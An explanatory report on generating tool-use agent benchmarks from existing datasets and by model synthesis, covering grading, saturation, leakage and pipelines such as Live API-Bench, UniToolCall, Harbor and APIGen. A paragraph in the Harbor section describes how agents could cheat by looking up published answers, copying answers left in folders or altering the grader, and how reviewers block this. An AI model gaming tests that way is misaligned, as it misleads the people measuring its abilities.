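# Generating agent tests automatically from existing datasets: methods, quality control and inherited bias

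## What is an agent test case, and why generate one automatically?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools are ordinary software functions, such as a web search or a command that issues a refund. The model writes a function's name and arguments, a program runs the function and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring each attempt. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how these benchmarks moved from checking whether a call had valid syntax and arguments to checking whether an agent finished a whole job. Many people still write these tasks by hand, while others use pipelines that convert an existing dataset into agent tasks or have a language model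 write new ones.

### The parts of a test case

Changing a flight booking is an example of a single agent task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark of this kind of customer-service work, built at Sierra, a company that develops customer-service agents. Its fictional airline has 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools. To change a passenger's flight, an agent might call `get_reservation_details` to find the booking, `search_direct_flight` to list the alternatives and `update_reservation_flights` to make the change. A test case built around this task has six parts.

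| Part | What it is | In a flight change |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What the user wants | "Move my flight to the cheapest direct one tomorrow, on my saved card" |
| Starting state | The environment before the agent acts | The customer's profile, the present booking, the flights on offer |
| Tools | The functions the agent may call | Look up a booking, search flights, change a booking |
| Gold sequence | The calls that the benchmark records as a correct solution | The two look-ups, then the change with the right flight and card |
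| Target state | The state that counts as success | The same database with the passenger on the new flight |
| Grader | The program or model that decides pass or fail | A comparison of the final database with the target |

Most of the work in building a test case is making its parts agree with each other. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer. If its instructions leave out the payment method, it may name a different card on each run, and the final database will differ too. Yao and colleagues therefore reworded each instruction until only one outcome was possible. The gold sequence must also follow the airline's written policy, which forbids changes to a basic economy ticket. An agent asked to change one must refuse and offer to cancel and rebook, so the same opening request can have a completely different gold sequence depending on the passenger's ticket.

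### Three ways of grading

A grader can match the agent's calls against the recorded ones. For its simpler tasks, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) parses the model's call into a syntax tree and compares it with a reference call, as *Notation Matters* (2026) describes. This method is quick and repeatable, but it may fail an agent that reaches the same result with different calls.

A grader that compares final states lets the agent reach the correct state by any route. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) reports that for BFCL's longer conversations, the checker runs the model's calls on one copy of the environment and the reference calls on another, then compares the two. It allows extra calls if the state still matches the reference and the reference results still appear. An agent can therefore violate policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.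 *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that even an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because some requests are impossible by design and should leave the database unchanged.

Programs cannot check some outcomes, such as whether code is readable, so a builder may use a model judge, a second language model that assesses the work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches, using tests to check whether a code change works and a model to review its quality. Because a judge's accuracy varies by field, Zhu and colleagues want builders to show evidence that it is accurate, gives consistent results and agrees with human judgments.

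### Why builders automate

The most obvious reason to generate test cases automatically is that writing them by hand takes so much work. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a person creating a single task must write the instructions, configure the environment, derive the right calls and verify that the target state is consistent and reachable. In the extreme case of FrontierCode, open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks, or over 6,000 hours in total.

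Pipelines are far cheaper, though the cost of generating a task can greatly understate the cost of getting a usable one. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents can reason about what others know, reports $0.74 to generate one task but $9.70 to get one worth keeping, because the pipeline makes about 13 attempts for each task that passes its filters. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), which builds tasks for personal assistants, reports that each accepted task costs $35 to $40 and takes one to two hours. It stops at 40 tasks, citing the expense of construction and evaluation. A task from either pipeline is not equivalent to a week of a maintainer's judgement, and most of the money spent on an automated pipeline can go on producing and rejecting bad tasks.

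The second pressure is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models score near the ceiling and the gaps between them are too small to distinguish from noise. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. It approaches 1 as the top scores converge. Of 60 widely used text benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7 or more, the level they label high. Among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was already 42.9%.

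That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To keep very large test sets from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test items rather than the number itself. For a benchmark of 500 items whose best model scores 80% and whose fifth-best scores 77%, the index is about 0.94 with the square root and about 0.26 with the full 500, so the same scores can be classed as "very high" saturation or "low". In their sensitivity check, using the full number left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same category, although the order from least to most saturated barely changed.

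Scores on agent benchmarks have risen quickly. In 2024 the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, solved 35.2% of the airline tasks. By 2026 frontier models "routinely break 80%" on the airline, retail and telecom tasks, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. The best score on a newer, harder set of banking tasks rose from 25.5% at its release in March 2026 to 37.4% within months. In coding, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks from code repositories, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it also estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. Terminal-Bench's developers cited saturated tasks and bunched scores as reasons to build version 3.0 of the benchmark, which tests command-line work.

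Researchers dispute whether new tasks are the right fix for saturated benchmarks. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored released runs of eight benchmarks and traced much of the saturation to pass/fail grading. On ALE-Bench, contest scores separate the top ten agents, but all ten tie when the pass mark is the median human's result. Hu proposes graded credit on the existing tasks. That works well when a task produces a quantity, such as a program's speed. A customer-service task such as changing a flight has much less to grade by degree, so builders of those tests have more reason to want new tasks.

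The saturation study provides evidence both for and against automation. Larger test sets were less saturated, and pipelines can easily produce many test cases. But expert-curated benchmarks also resisted saturation better than others of similar age, and pipelines reduce the use of experts. Fully synthetic benchmarks showed low saturation, but they are too recent for this to be strong evidence.

The third reason is leakage, which happens when test items end up in models' training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) likens this to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. It reports an experiment in which one model questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks drawn from public code. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for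 some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number.

A pipeline can replace leaked items with new ones, but this helps only if models haven't seen the material in the new items. If that material comes from a public dataset, models may already have trained on it. Keeping tests private is another defence, though private benchmarks can still saturate. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private.

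### Conversion, synthesis and training data

Conversion turns items from a source dataset into test cases, using rules, a model or both. Live API-Bench, for example, starts from an existing collection of questions about databases. In synthesis, a language model writes new test cases from tool descriptions or an environment. TASTE, the generator of Keren and colleagues, picks a sequence of tools, then has a model invent a customer and a request to fit it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) had earlier taken a step toward this with a program that assembles checkable tasks from small components.

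Conversion starts with questions whose answers someone has already settled, and sometimes with tasks that real people wanted done. Both the faults and the range of the resulting tests come from the source dataset. Synthesis can target any combination of tools, but no one outside the pipeline has confirmed the answers. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, finds a similar trade-off across benchmarks in general: expert-written tasks specify their requirements most precisely, while tasks taken from professional workspaces are closest to the jobs people delegate.

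Many pipelines combine conversion and synthesis. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made 242 coding tasks from records of developers working with coding agents. The starting state and reference solution are the code before and after each piece of work, taken directly from the record. Much of the rest is synthesized. A model writes the task description, because in 87.6% of cases the developer had added or revised requirements after the opening message. A model also writes the tests, because 57.9% of the recorded solutions had changed no test files.

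The same techniques also produce training data, and much of the early work had that aim. The survey by Hu and colleagues lists ToolAlpaca, ToolLLM and APIGen, all sources of synthetic tool-use examples, among methods for training models. A pipeline that is good enough for training data may be far too error-prone for a benchmark. A few random faults have little effect among thousands of sound training examples, though a fault that repeats throughout can still teach a model a bad habit. In a benchmark, each faulty test directly affects the score. τ-bench's airline set has 50 tasks, so each one is worth two percentage points. Five impossible tasks would limit a perfect agent to 90%, and five that any agent can pass would give a useless agent 10%.

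### Validity, coverage and difficulty

Keren and colleagues name three properties that a set of tests needs. The first is validity, which means that a program can check success automatically and that an agent can reach the target state from the starting state and the request. Zhu and colleagues split a similar idea into two parts. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill being tested, so a flight request that omits the travel date breaks it. Outcome validity means that the agent succeeded whenever the grader passes it. A grader lacks this if it checks the new flight but ignores which card the agent charged.

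Coverage is how much of the range of realistic tasks and tool combinations the test cases exercise. Keren and colleagues measure it using the ordered list of tool names in each gold sequence. By that measure, 50 differently worded requests to change a flight add almost no more coverage than one if they all need the same calls. Bizarre tool combinations could still score well, so Keren and colleagues also want the tests to reflect common patterns of use.

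Difficult test cases make it possible to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Some of the difficulty comes from the gold sequence, which may be long or involve many changes to the database. The rest comes from the situation, such as a vague request, an unhelpful customer, or a fully booked flight on the route the passenger wants.

A hard test and a broken one produce similar scores, because agents fail both. When Yao and colleagues read 40 of GPT-4o's failures on the retail tasks, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in their own instructions, even though people had carefully written and revised the tasks. A pipeline that keeps whatever agents fail will therefore collect broken tasks along with hard ones. Keeping only tasks that some agent has solved discards those too difficult for that agent, which may be the ones needed to test a stronger model.

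### What "bias" refers to

Writers on generated benchmarks use the word "bias" for several problems, including inherited errors and coverage gaps. An inherited error is a fault in the source dataset that survives into the test case. If the dataset records the wrong fare as the answer, an agent that finds the right fare fails. A coverage gap is a kind of task that the benchmark leaves out, and it can exist even when every test is correct. A benchmark full of flight changes with no refund disputes measures only how well an agent handles flight changes.

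Self-bias is the tendency of a benchmark made or graded by a model to favour that model. It matters most for rankings, since it can place one model above another of equal skill. It can also affect benchmarks that people write largely by hand. Yao and colleagues wrote the τ-bench instructions themselves but tuned them by watching a GPT-4-turbo agent attempt each task. They acknowledge "some element of implicit bias" as a result, but did not measure its size.

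## How is an existing dataset converted into tool-use tests?

A dataset is a good candidate for conversion if it records, in a form that a program can read, how to get from each request to its answer. Text-to-SQL datasets do this unusually well. Researchers built them to test whether a model could write queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each item includes a plain-English question, a database, and an SQL query that answers the question. Running the query produces the answer. A query also consists of separate operations, such as joining two tables or keeping certain rows, so a program can break it into a series of tool calls.

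*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues at IBM, 2025) converts questions from BIRD, a large text-to-SQL collection written by crowd workers, into tool-use tests. It uses BIRD's development set, which has 1,534 questions about 11 databases on subjects such as Formula 1, California schools and a student club. The databases average 7 tables, 73 columns and 358,000 rows. The questions were made into three sets of tests, SLOT, SEL and REST, which differ in how much of the work each tool does. Comparing them shows how much a score depends on the tools the converter chooses to provide.

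### One question in three formats

One of the questions about the student club is "What's Angela Sanders's major?" The recorded query joins the table of members to the table of majors, keeps the row with that first and last name, and returns the name of the major, which is Business.

To make a SLOT test, a program called Sqlglot parses the query into a syntax tree, which separates its clauses. The pipeline goes through the clauses in a fixed order, starting with joins and row conditions, and turns them into calls to seven general tools that Elder and colleagues wrote by hand. The gold sequence for this question has three calls:

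1. `filter_data` keeps the rows where the first name equals "Angela".
2. `filter_data` takes that result and keeps the rows where the last name equals "Sanders".
3. `retrieve_data` returns the column with the name of the major.

Each filter saves its output to a file and returns the file's location, so the model never has to copy a large table from one call into the next. The test program joins the tables before the agent starts, so the agent gets one combined table and never has to work out which of the original tables hold the answer. Elder and colleagues left the join out of the sequence because the models struggled even without it.

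SEL turns the options of these general tools into separate tools. SLOT has one filter with a setting for the type of comparison, while SEL has a filter for each type, such as `select_data_equal_to` and `select_data_greater_than`. Each column also gets its own retrieval tool, so returning three columns takes three calls. The question about Sanders still needs two filters and a retrieval, but the agent has to find them in a much longer list of tools.

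REST goes furthest and aims to answer each question with a single call. A REST endpoint is a web address that a program calls, usually with parameters, to get data. Mistral-Large, a language model, receives the questions and their SQL queries and writes server code with an endpoint for each question. It is instructed to turn the specific values in a query into parameters, so the endpoint for this question would take a first and last name and return a major. The pipeline then merges endpoints that do the same thing, such as `getEmployees` and `getAllEmployees`. Finally, it calls each endpoint, compares the result with that of the original SQL query, and discards any endpoint that still fails to match after a couple of attempts.

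A second model, Mixtral 8x22B, makes that comparison because an endpoint may return the right data in a different layout. Its instructions allow the right answer to appear inside a longer response. This avoids rejecting good endpoints over formatting but could let through an endpoint that returns the correct value along with several wrong ones.

An endpoint can return the right output and still make a poor test. One question asks for the highest rate of free-meal eligibility among schools in Alameda County, and its SQL query sorts the rates and returns the top one. Mistral-Large described the matching endpoint as "Get free meal count ratio for a given county". The endpoint returns only the highest ratio, but nothing in the list an agent chooses from shows that. Another endpoint, `get_mail_street_highest_frpm`, takes no parameters, so it can only answer the question it came from.

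### How many questions survive

The SLOT conversion kept 665 (43%) of the 1,534 questions in the development set, SEL kept 651 (42%) and REST kept 1,257 (82%). SLOT and SEL kept fewer mostly because their parser needs queries that can be converted into a linear sequence of calls, so Elder and colleagues excluded nested queries and some other complex types. REST wraps queries in server code, which can handle almost any query structure. REST keeps the most questions but requires the least planning, because one call is always enough.

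The three sets contain 2,573 tests in total but draw on at most 1,534 questions, so at least 1,039 tests repeat a question in another format. Pooling the sets therefore gives less independent evidence than 2,573 different questions would.

| | SLOT | SEL | REST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in the whole set | 7 | 1,256 | 1,250 |
| Tools shown per question (average) | 7 | 49 | 125 |
| Calls in the gold sequence (average) | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1 |
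| Questions kept | 665 (43%) | 651 (42%) | 1,257 (82%) |
| Best score, all calls written at once | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Best score, one call at a time | 15% | 17% | 50% |

### How the format changed the scores

Elder and colleagues first had ten models write the whole sequence of calls at once, without seeing any results. The best completion rates were 7% on SLOT, 16% on SEL and 47% on REST. The models are from around 2024, so these rates are outdated, but the differences between formats still show how much a converter's choices can change a score.

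Breaking the query into small operations, as SLOT does, made questions much harder to answer than writing SQL directly. GPT-4o answered 39% of the SLOT questions when it wrote SQL, but only 3% when it used the SLOT tools. The REST questions became easier with tools, because each endpoint contains the finished query. All seven models that Elder and colleagues tested both ways did better with endpoints than with SQL, and GPT-4o scored 38% with endpoints and 29% with SQL.

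Some of the gap came from how the models formatted their output, which also affected the rankings. Most SLOT failures occurred because a model didn't produce the structured format needed to chain calls together. DeepSeek-V3 came first on SLOT but eighth of ten on REST, where it wrote out reasoning that was hard for the test program to parse. GPT-4o tended to answer the REST questions itself instead of calling a tool. Watt-tool-8B, a small model specialised for tool calling, scored 1% on SLOT but came second on REST with 43%.

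Elder and colleagues also ran four of the models as agents that read the result of each call before choosing the next, for up to ten turns. GPT-4o improved from 3% to 15% on SLOT and from 38% to 50% on REST. Other gains were small. Qwen2.5-72B, the best model on SEL, went from 16% to 17% there, and Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 42% on REST. On SLOT, the agents got stuck repeating a step in 32% to 60% of the tests, depending on the model, compared with at most 5% on REST.

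Some questions require the agent to see the results of its calls. One asks for the defensive work rate of the footballer Kevin Berigaud on a particular date. The agent has to shorten each entry in the date column to its first ten characters before filtering, but the column's description doesn't mention this. An agent can find out by looking at the data, while a model that writes all its calls in advance has to guess, which can make a test that is fair to the agent nearly impossible for the model.

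In one of two further experiments that changed the tools, Elder and colleagues replaced the names of tools and arguments with labels such as `func_12` but kept the descriptions. Agents' scores fell by only about 3% on REST but dropped almost to zero on SLOT and SEL. They suggest that REST's detailed descriptions made the names less important. That is plausible, because Mistral-Large wrote each description from the query for a particular question, so an agent can often succeed on REST by choosing the tool whose description most resembles the question.

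In the other experiment, they removed REST tools at random but always kept the correct one. With 90% of the tools gone, leaving 6 to 15 depending on the database, the best agent completed 71% of the tests, up from 50% with the full list. So the long list accounts for some of the difficulty. Some of the remaining failures could be due to wrong arguments or misleading descriptions, like the one for free meals.

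### Converting dialogues and labelled sentences

Besides SQL queries, a program can also turn the labelled sentences used to develop earlier voice assistants into tool calls. Developers labelled each sentence with an intent, meaning what the user wants, and slots, meaning the details. In "play some jazz", the intent is to play music and the slot is the genre. The intent maps naturally onto a tool's name, and the slots map onto its arguments. *API-BLEND* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) converts several older datasets this way, mainly to produce training data. The five largest yielded about 159,000 training examples and 11,600 test examples.

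Basu and colleagues used fixed rules where the labels were complete enough. TopV2, for example, has about 180,000 labelled requests to an assistant on subjects such as alarms, music and messaging. The rules turned each intent into a call and each slot into an argument. They also removed duplicates, ambiguous cases and requests with no supported intent, which left about 114,000 requests.

Basu and colleagues did more work to convert ATIS, a set of queries about flights, and SNIPS, a set of voice commands. They started from collections in which other researchers had joined up to three sentences with words such as "and" to make longer requests. Those collections listed all of a request's details (slots) together, so a program couldn't match each one to its call. Basu and colleagues therefore split the requests back into the original sentences, converted each sentence into a call, and then rejoined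 the sentences and the calls.

ToolQA is a set of questions that require looking something up. It includes the final answers but not the steps for reaching them. Its questions came from templates, and its developers had published code for answering each template. Basu and colleagues turned that code into sequences of tool calls, which produced 358 tests using 17 tools.

The Schema-Guided Dialogue collection has about 20,000 conversations between a person and a virtual assistant. Its annotations already include the tool calls, but no single request covers them because the user gives the details over several turns. Basu and colleagues had a language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, turn each call into a sentence, then joined the sentences into one request. They didn't summarise the conversation itself because it also contained the results of the calls, which added noise to the summaries. Afterwards they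 removed examples whose request didn't match the calls. They used the same method on a second dialogue collection, MultiWOZ.

This keeps the request and the gold sequence consistent but makes the request artificial. A model that writes a request from a list of calls tends to mention little beyond what the calls need, so the hesitations and changes of mind in the original conversation disappear. The conversion of BIRD, by contrast, keeps the question exactly as a person wrote it.

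A correct label for a sentence can also become a harmful instruction when a converter treats it as a call. One TopV2 request reads "Remind me to email Joy about the details with the new client tonight". In API-BLEND, Basu and colleagues convert it into two calls, `SEND_MESSAGE` and `CREATE_REMINDER`. An agent that ran both would send an email that the user only wanted to be reminded to write. Running the calls against a real mailbox would expose the mistake, but API-BLEND grades by comparing the names, arguments and order of the calls with the recorded ones, so an agent that correctly sets only the reminder would lose marks.

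### Converting one benchmark into another format

Conversion can also start from an existing tool-use benchmark. These benchmarks store requests and calls in different formats, and each has its own grading program, so testing a model on several of them takes a lot of separate engineering. *UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts seven of them to a single format that records a query, an action, an observation and an answer.

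The conversion kept the user's request, the correct calls, and the tools' names, descriptions and arguments. It standardised the labels for who is speaking and replaced each benchmark's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives, with its own. The converted data includes real tool results for only two of the seven benchmarks. In the other five, the space for those results is often empty. If the original had a final written answer, the converted version keeps it, but that answer doesn't count towards the score.

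Liang and colleagues left out requests in languages other than English, tests with no unique correct call, and dialogues in which the agent must ask the user for missing details. As a result, the combined benchmark does not test two important abilities, recognising that no tool fits a request and asking a question before acting. They later removed tests that depended on tools missing from their cleaned-up collection, from which they had dropped duplicates and tools with incomplete definitions. They had also dropped tools with time-related arguments, because the benchmarks use different rules for interpreting relative dates.

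| Benchmark | Tests considered | After conversion | After the tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3 | 4,441 | 3,065 | 984 |
| ACEBench | 250 | 250 | 59 |
| Seal-Tools | 1,354 | 1,354 | 579 |
| HammerBench | 13,054 | 6,531 | 4,340 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 1,000 | 1,000 | 51 |
| API-Bank | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| ToolAlpaca | 214 | 209 | 115 |
| Total | 20,363 | 12,459 | 6,163 |

The tool filter cut the converted tests by about half, but very unevenly. ComplexFuncBench lost 95% of its tests, while HammerBench supplies 70% of the final set. An average over all the tests is therefore mostly a HammerBench score, so Liang and colleagues also report an average that weights each benchmark equally. The filters also changed the kinds of tasks. Among the remaining BFCL tests that need several calls, 141 have calls that can run in parallel, and only 3 consist purely of calls that depend on earlier results.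 Those 3 tests give almost no evidence about how well a model handles dependent steps.

UniToolCall also changes how BFCL's longer conversations are graded. It matches the agent's calls against the recorded calls instead of comparing final states, which is stricter about how the agent reaches a result. It also usually presents 20 tools for each test, including wrong ones that resemble the right one. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B picked the right tool in 96.1% of single-call tests when it was given only the required tool, but in 66.9% when it was given 20. The choice of tool list can therefore change a score by 29 points even when the questions stay the same.

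Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion may lose features specific to the original benchmarks. This matters less for comparing models within the new format, since every model faces the same changes. However, UniToolCall scores aren't comparable with scores from the original benchmarks.

Giving the model more freedom can change a score just as much. *LITA* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converted three coding benchmarks into agent tasks using a template that gives the agent the starting files, the task, the expected final state of the files, and a way to check the solution. One of the benchmarks, Aider Polyglot, has 225 programming exercises. Its usual setup guides the model through a fixed procedure with two attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.4% in that setup and 97.8% as an agent with up to 50 turns.

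The change also removed most of the difference between strong models. Claude Opus 4 led Sonnet 4 by 14 points in the usual setup, but trailed it by no more than 1.5 points when both ran as agents. Dai and colleagues argue that eventual success better reflects how people use coding agents. They may well be right, but the converted benchmark measures something different from the original and is nearly saturated for these models.

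### Testing whether an adapted benchmark reproduces its scores

Anyone who wants a converted benchmark's scores to keep their original meaning has to test for that directly. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest effort of this kind, which has moved more than 80 benchmarks into a shared system called Harbor. Each Harbor task has an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution. A benchmark needs only one adapter to work with every supported agent, so connecting 80 benchmarks to 22 agents takes about 100 pieces of software instead of up to 1,760.

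Contributors to Harbor first translate the tasks and rebuild the environment. They then run the original benchmark's reference solutions, which should all pass, and explain any that fail. Finally, they run what Shi and colleagues call a parity experiment. The same agent, with the same model, tools, prompt and settings, attempts the tasks in both the original benchmark and the Harbor version, usually three times in each. An automated reviewer, human reviewers and a team leader check the work before Harbor accepts it.

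For each side, Shi and colleagues report the mean score and its standard error, s/√k, where s is the standard deviation across runs and k is the number of runs. An adapter passes if the two means agree within a margin consistent with their standard errors. When an adapter fails, contributors debug it and rerun the experiment. They document any difference they can't remove, such as reliance on an outside service with unpredictable results.

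The conditions need to match this closely because differences in prompts, default settings, base software or scoring scripts can shift results by several points even when the tasks are identical, as Shi and colleagues found. Comparing a new setup's scores with published ones doesn't show what caused a gap. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Dai and colleagues' agent scored 35.6% with GPT-4.1, while OpenAI reported 52.0% for the same model. The difference could come from the prompts, the tools or the way each agent worked.

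Many Harbor adapters did well in this process. All 3,641 reference solutions passed in the adapted version of BFCL, as did all 165 for GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and other tools. For DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, the original and adapted scores on 479 tasks had no statistically significant difference.

An adapted benchmark can pass a parity experiment and still produce sizeably different scores from the original. Suppose the original benchmark gives 50% and the adapted one 46%, each with a standard error of 2 points. The standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be chance. The adapter might pass even if it made the tasks harder. Noisy runs make this more likely because they widen the margin. Such a test isn't precise enough for a user who wants to compare two models that are 3 points apart, one run with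 Harbor and the other on the original benchmark.

Many experiments also cover only a small share of the tasks. The BFCL experiment used 123 of 3,641 tasks, with the agent Codex running GPT-4o-mini. The experiment for CyberGym, a security benchmark with very large software environments, used 10 of 1,507. Several other adapters were compared with the original benchmark only indirectly. Contributors compared the original with an older Terminal-Bench version, then compared that version with the Harbor version. For Aider Polyglot, the two comparisons used different models and numbers of runs, and small discrepancies in each could add up to a larger one.

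For benchmarks that originally tested a model without an agent, parity has a narrower meaning. Shi and colleagues add an agent to a copy of the original benchmark and compare that copy with the Harbor version. Agreement shows that the adapter handles the tasks and grading correctly. Even when the two versions agree, the agent's score often differs from what the model would have scored in the original test. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, agents that could write code scored substantially higher than models answering directly.

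Reference solutions and a parity experiment both missed a serious fault in the adapter for GAIA2, which tests agents in simulated apps where events happen while the agent works. All 800 reference solutions passed, and the parity experiment ran the benchmark's official agent on 100 tasks. Reviewers later examined four tasks that the strongest models had mostly failed. In all four, the adapter never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so every attempt ran out of time whatever the agent did. The earlier checks may have missed this because the main evaluation used general command-line agents, which connect to GAIA2 differently from the official agent.

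The reviewers were choosing tasks for Harbor-Index, a small benchmark made from the hardest tasks in the collection. Across more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. Because selecting hard tasks also selects broken ones, that rate doesn't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. Some faults came from the original benchmarks, and others, like the one in GAIA2, came from the conversion.

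Adding an agent can also create new ways to cheat. If a task includes a recognisable identifier and the agent has internet access, it may find the published dataset and copy the answer. It might also find answers carelessly left in a folder, or alter the grading software if the grader runs in the same environment as the agent. Checking that reference solutions pass won't reveal these problems, and a parity experiment can miss them too, since an agent with the same access on both sides could cheat equally well on each. Shi and colleagues now look for these weaknesses during review and require contributors to restrict the network, hide identifiers or isolate the grader before Harbor accepts an adapter.

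When the original benchmark contains errors, contributors must choose between reproducing them faithfully and correcting them. DA-Code's published grading script needed 11 corrections before the benchmark's own reference answers received full marks. For AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, contributors corrected two recorded answers and removed a third task. Such repairs make the adapted benchmark more accurate but weaken comparisons with older scores. Harbor requires contributors to document every departure from the original, so that users can tell whether a different score might be due to a change in the test.

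## How do language models write new tool-use tests?

Conversion only works if someone has already collected questions and answers that suit the tools. A company that wants to test an agent on its own booking system rarely has such a dataset, so it may have a language model write the tests instead. Most pipelines follow four steps. First, a program picks a few tools from a library. A model then reads their descriptions and writes a request that could be fulfilled with those tools. Next, the same model or another one writes the tool calls that fulfill the request, and these calls become the gold sequence. Finally, filters discard candidates that look faulty.

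Two datasets from 2023, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, established this approach. ToolBench uses 16,464 tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services. ChatGPT wrote descriptions of the tools, and language models then generated both the requests and the calls. ToolAlpaca contains about 3,000 cases built in simulation from randomly chosen tools, with documentation written by ChatGPT. Both datasets are now mainly of historical interest. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) argues that most such datasets had not been checked rigorously, and presents a pipeline designed around checking.

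### How APIGen samples and checks its data

Liu and colleagues at Salesforce started with ToolBench's tools. They removed those that took no parameters, had badly garbled documentation or returned errors when tried. This left 3,539 tools, about a fifth of the original collection, and they then added 134 Python functions.

For each batch, the program randomly draws one or more tools, a few seed examples and a prompt template. The seed examples are pairs of requests and calls that show the model what to produce, and the template sets the form of the request. Some requests need one call to one tool, while others require choosing between tools or making several calls. For instance, asking for the weather in both Palo Alto and Paris takes two calls to the same tool. Some templates specify vague or misspelled requests to imitate real users. The model then writes several requests and their calls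 in a single response.

Each candidate goes through three checks in order:

1. The format check confirms that a program can read the output, and that every function and argument in the calls exists in the tools supplied.
2. The execution check runs the calls and rejects any that fail, for example because an argument has the wrong type or the service times out.
3. The meaning check gives a second language model the request, the available tools, the calls and their results, and asks whether the calls do what the user wanted. If a user asks two questions and the calls answer only one, the candidate should fail here.

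Candidates that pass all three checks join the pool of seed examples for later batches. Liu and colleagues aimed for 40,000 candidates from each of four generator models, and the table shows the share of that target lost at each check.

| Generator model | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed meaning | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 10.8% | 38.7% | 16.1% | 34.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8.3% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 38.5% |
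| Mixtral-8x22B | 4.2% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 2.0% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 84.1% |

The published counts for Mixtral-8x7B add up to only 39,000, so its row totals less than 100%. These models are old, but the table shows that running the calls doesn't catch every bad example. Among candidates whose calls ran successfully, the meaning check rejected 34% from Mixtral-8x7B and 6% from DeepSeek-V2-Chat. Liu and colleagues released about 60,000 examples, all from the two models with the highest pass rates.

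Three people then inspected 600 of the released examples and found problems in 28 (4.7%), such as inaccurate argument values or unnecessary calls. Liu and colleagues describe these problems as minor, but if a benchmark compares calls exactly, a wrong value in the gold sequence causes every agent that gives the correct value to fail.

Liu and colleagues built APIGen mainly to train models, and their 7-billion-parameter model ranked sixth on BFCL in June 2024. They also list evaluation as an intended use. Each record contains a request, a set of tools and a gold sequence of calls, so adding a program that compares calls makes it a simple test case. But the pipeline only covers requests that a model can answer in a single turn, so it produces no multi-turn conversations.

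The same records can also provide tests in which the right response is to make no call. Liu and colleagues made 8,000 such training examples by removing a tool or required parameter that the answer depended on, then changing the recorded answer to an empty call or an explanation. A benchmark builder could do the same to test whether agents recognise that no tool fits, which UniToolCall's converted tests do not measure.

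### Writing the request or the calls first

In APIGen, a model writes the request and its tool calls together. Other pipelines produce one before the other, which affects where mistakes are likely to appear.

Starting with the request makes it easier to describe something a person might want. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this order to build tasks on Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and each server is a program that offers a set of them. The pipeline picked two to five servers from the same category, and the model DeepSeek-Chat wrote a task that needed several of their tools but didn't name any. In one task, the agent must find morning high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai next Wednesday and add them to a travel list.

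A model scored each draft out of ten, and the pipeline discarded any that scored below 9 for solvability or below 6 for usefulness. Agents attempted the remaining tasks, and a model judge and human reviewers assessed the attempts. The final set has 201 tasks, which take an average of 4.4 calls each.

A high solvability score is only a prediction, though, and something still has to find the correct answer. In *ComplexFuncBench*, Zhong, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 1,000 travel requests and then try to answer them with real booking tools. The recorded calls contained severe errors in their order and argument values, and many attempts failed at the first step. This is a basic problem with writing the request first, because the model is less likely to produce a correct gold sequence for a harder request.

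If the pipeline starts with the calls, it can run them and get their exact results before a model writes a matching request. TASTE works in roughly this order. The request may read like a list of instructions, though, or not require every call. Suppose the calls check the weather in Lisbon and then search for flights, and the model writes "Find me a flight to Lisbon on Friday". An agent has no reason to check the weather, but a grader that expects both calls will fail an agent that doesn't.

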